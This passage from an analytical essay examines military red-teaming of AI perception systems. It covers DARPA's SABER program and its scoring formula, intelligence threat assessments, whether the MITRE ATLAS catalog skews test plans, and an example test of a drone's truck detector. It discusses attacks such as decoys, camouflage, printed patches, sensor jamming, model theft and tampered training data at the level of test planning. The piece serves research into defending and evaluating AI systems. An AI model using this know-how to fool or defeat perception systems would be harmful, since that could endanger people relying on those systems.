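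The planners still considered military methods. One of Bastian's slides illustrates an attack on infrared target recognition that uses a decoy and camouflage. The program covers four kinds of attack: attacks with physical objects, calculated attacks on models, hacking, and electronic warfare, which includes interfering with sensors. DARPA excluded generative AI from the program.

SABER has two main exercises, each with four weeklong experiments spread over nine months:

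| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and possibly thermal |
| System's task | Drive itself to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Make more missions fail |

The red team has to cope with changing light, weather, glare and viewing angles, and consider several sensors at once. DARPA planned to vary how much the team knows about the system. If the program started in November 2025 as planned, the drone exercise should run from December 2026 to August 2027.

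DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single score:

score = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. If a drone usually completes 80% of its missions but only 40% under attack, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights θ add to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters.

The table compares invented attacks under two sets of weights:

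| Attack | P | T | C | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| Simple decoy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.33 | 2.27 |
| Optimized patch | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 2.56 |

The score can favor cheap, crude methods of the kind armies already use, whereas an ATLAS maturity label doesn't account for cost. But the result depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, doing nothing scores higher than the patch, even though the patch cuts the system's normal performance by 70%. DARPA left the weights open and will presumably have to give most of the weight to performance.

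SABER is fairly good evidence that military planners can design relevant tests without citing a catalog. It doesn't show that they ignored the catalogs, since applicants may well use ATLAS. Bastian also models AI testing on the Pentagon's phases for cybersecurity testing, so a plan could resemble ATLAS because both draw on the same security tradition.

Bastian also states in the slides that operational AI red teaming "does not exist" and that no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for such teams. If that was roughly right in March 2025, few test plans existed for the catalogs to skew. Bastian was promoting a program to fill this gap, so had a reason to emphasize it. The Pentagon had in fact run its medical chatbot exercise months before, though that wasn't a battlefield test.

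SABER could influence later test plans more than ATLAS does. DARPA names the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command among the intended users of SABER's results. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. The most useful methods might therefore reach military testers without appearing in a public catalog.

### Threat assessments for weapon programs

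People who plan tests of a major weapon also have information from intelligence agencies. Large American weapon programs have traditionally had their own threat assessment, in which intelligence analysts describe the enemy weapons and tactics the system may face. In recent years this assessment has been called a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. These reports are usually classified.

A threat assessment is probably a better guide than ATLAS to what a particular enemy will do. An ATLAS entry applies to any attacker, whereas a threat assessment for a drone can describe the air defenses, jammers and camouflage of the army the drone is likely to face. Testers can then include these in their scenarios.

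It is much less clear whether the assessments cover attacks on models. The Department of Defense manual has the under secretary for intelligence advise the operational testing office, but the passage doesn't mention attacks on AI. The department's risk guide calls for an intelligence assessment of each AI system, but the purpose is to decide whether the system gives American forces a technical advantage that needs extra protection.

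I expect intelligence coverage to be uneven. Armies buy nets, decoys and jammers in bulk and train with them in the open, so analysts have a good chance of spotting them. But a planner who knows that an enemy owns 500 dummy tanks still doesn't know whether they would fool a particular neural network. An attack calculated on a captured drone might need only a few engineers and a printer, and intelligence agencies could easily miss it. Academic research and the NIST catalog are more useful for attacks of that kind, so planners should use them alongside intelligence.

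Not every team can do so. GAO found that some people lack the necessary clearances. A small contractor in that position might turn to ATLAS because it is free and public. If the catalogs do skew defense tests, they probably do so most often for such teams.

### A plan for testing a drone's vehicle detector

Suppose a red team has four weeks to test software that finds trucks in a drone's ordinary and infrared images. If the team searched ATLAS carefully, it would find technique AML.T0008.003, Physical Countermeasures. MITRE's definition covers printed patterns, disguises, decoys, and devices that disrupt sensors, such as laser pointers. So the catalog contains the general method an enemy would probably use.

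The team could easily overlook it, though. MITRE lists it under Acquire Infrastructure, next to internet domains and cloud services. The data file also assigns it to the "Enterprise" platform instead of "Predictive AI", so a team that selected only predictive AI techniques would miss it. Its maturity label is "demonstrated", so a team that kept only "realized" techniques would miss it too. MITRE's label is defensible because the wigs in the ID.me fraud, which might justify "realized", may not have fooled a model.

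The entry is little help with trucks. PromptRiskDB's *Physical Countermeasures*, a page on a site that republishes ATLAS data, links the technique to only one case, MITRE's own exercise against a commercial face identification service, and lists no defenses. The page of the same name in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalog of defensive methods, lists none for this technique either.

The planner would have to supply almost everything that makes the test military:

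| Condition | What the test should establish |
|---|---|
| Heat | Whether a decoy still looks like a truck in infrared an hour after the crew sets it up |
| Radar signature | If other sensors guide the drone, whether the decoy also returns a truck's echo |
| Range | The height at which the disguise stops working |
| Weather and light | Whether rain, glare or dusk helps the software or the enemy |
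| Jamming | What the drone does when it loses contact with its operator |
| Adaptation | How quickly the enemy can find a new disguise after the software improves |

Range alone can determine the result, as it did for the printed patches on RAND's Jeep. Jamming matters because it can cut the drone's link to an operator who might have recognized that a plywood truck had fooled the detector. If the drone can continue alone, nobody will correct the mistake.

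These conditions also multiply quickly. Four methods, three heights, three kinds of weather, and jamming either on or off give

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

At 20 flights each, the team would need 1,440 flights, which is hardly possible in four weeks. The Department of Defense manual mentions combinatorial testing, which can shorten the list. Twelve well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of conditions, such as a decoy in rain or a disguise during jamming, in 240 flights. The shorter plan could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a decoy that works only from high up and in rain.

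No fixed list can represent an enemy who adapts, so the team could set aside the last week for people who have seen the earlier results and can change the disguises in response. SABER's red team will likewise learn from one assessment to the next. CAISI's tests of AI agents showed that adapting an attack to its target can make a big difference.

In this example, ATLAS contributes perhaps one line to the plan. It is unlikely to lead a competent team to test prompt injection, because a vehicle detector has no prompts. It might lead the team to spend a few days on stolen models or tampered training data, and some of that work would be useful. Bastian's diagram of an AI-enabled drone includes both among the places where an enemy could attack. Attacks common in civilian life can also be serious military threats, so counting the civilian techniques in a plan would exaggerate any skew.

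### Evidence that would show a skew

An experiment would give the most direct evidence. Researchers could give 32 red teams the same description of a drone and the same threat assessment, then give ATLAS and the NIST document to a randomly chosen half. Judges who didn't know which teams had the catalogs would work out how much of each team's test plan went to attacks that the likely enemy could and would use.

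Thirty-two teams would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If the share of relevant testing typically varied by about 20 percentage points between teams, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference would be

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 20)² ≈ 16.

Detecting a 10-point difference would take about four times as many teams.

The teams should then carry out their plans on a detector with known weaknesses, because a plan that looks civilian might still find the important flaws. The catalogs could also improve the plans. Without them, a team might measure ordinary accuracy and never try to fool the model, in which case even a list that leans toward civilian attacks would help.

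An easier study could compare real test plans from before and after the July 2025 risk guide. A rise in tests for model theft would be some evidence that the guide influenced them, but programs may have changed for other reasons, such as adding more language models. Researchers would need to compare them with similar programs that didn't use the guide.

I don't know of any published study of either kind. SABER comes closest, because Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the program's techniques and tools will assess systems better than one without them. That comparison could show whether SABER's tools are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ATLAS or NIST.

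Outsiders would struggle to do the research because many military test plans are classified or controlled. GAO or the Pentagon's testing office would have a much better chance of getting access. Either could start by counting how many plans cite ATLAS technique numbers, and then ask the planners which tests they dropped to make room for those techniques.
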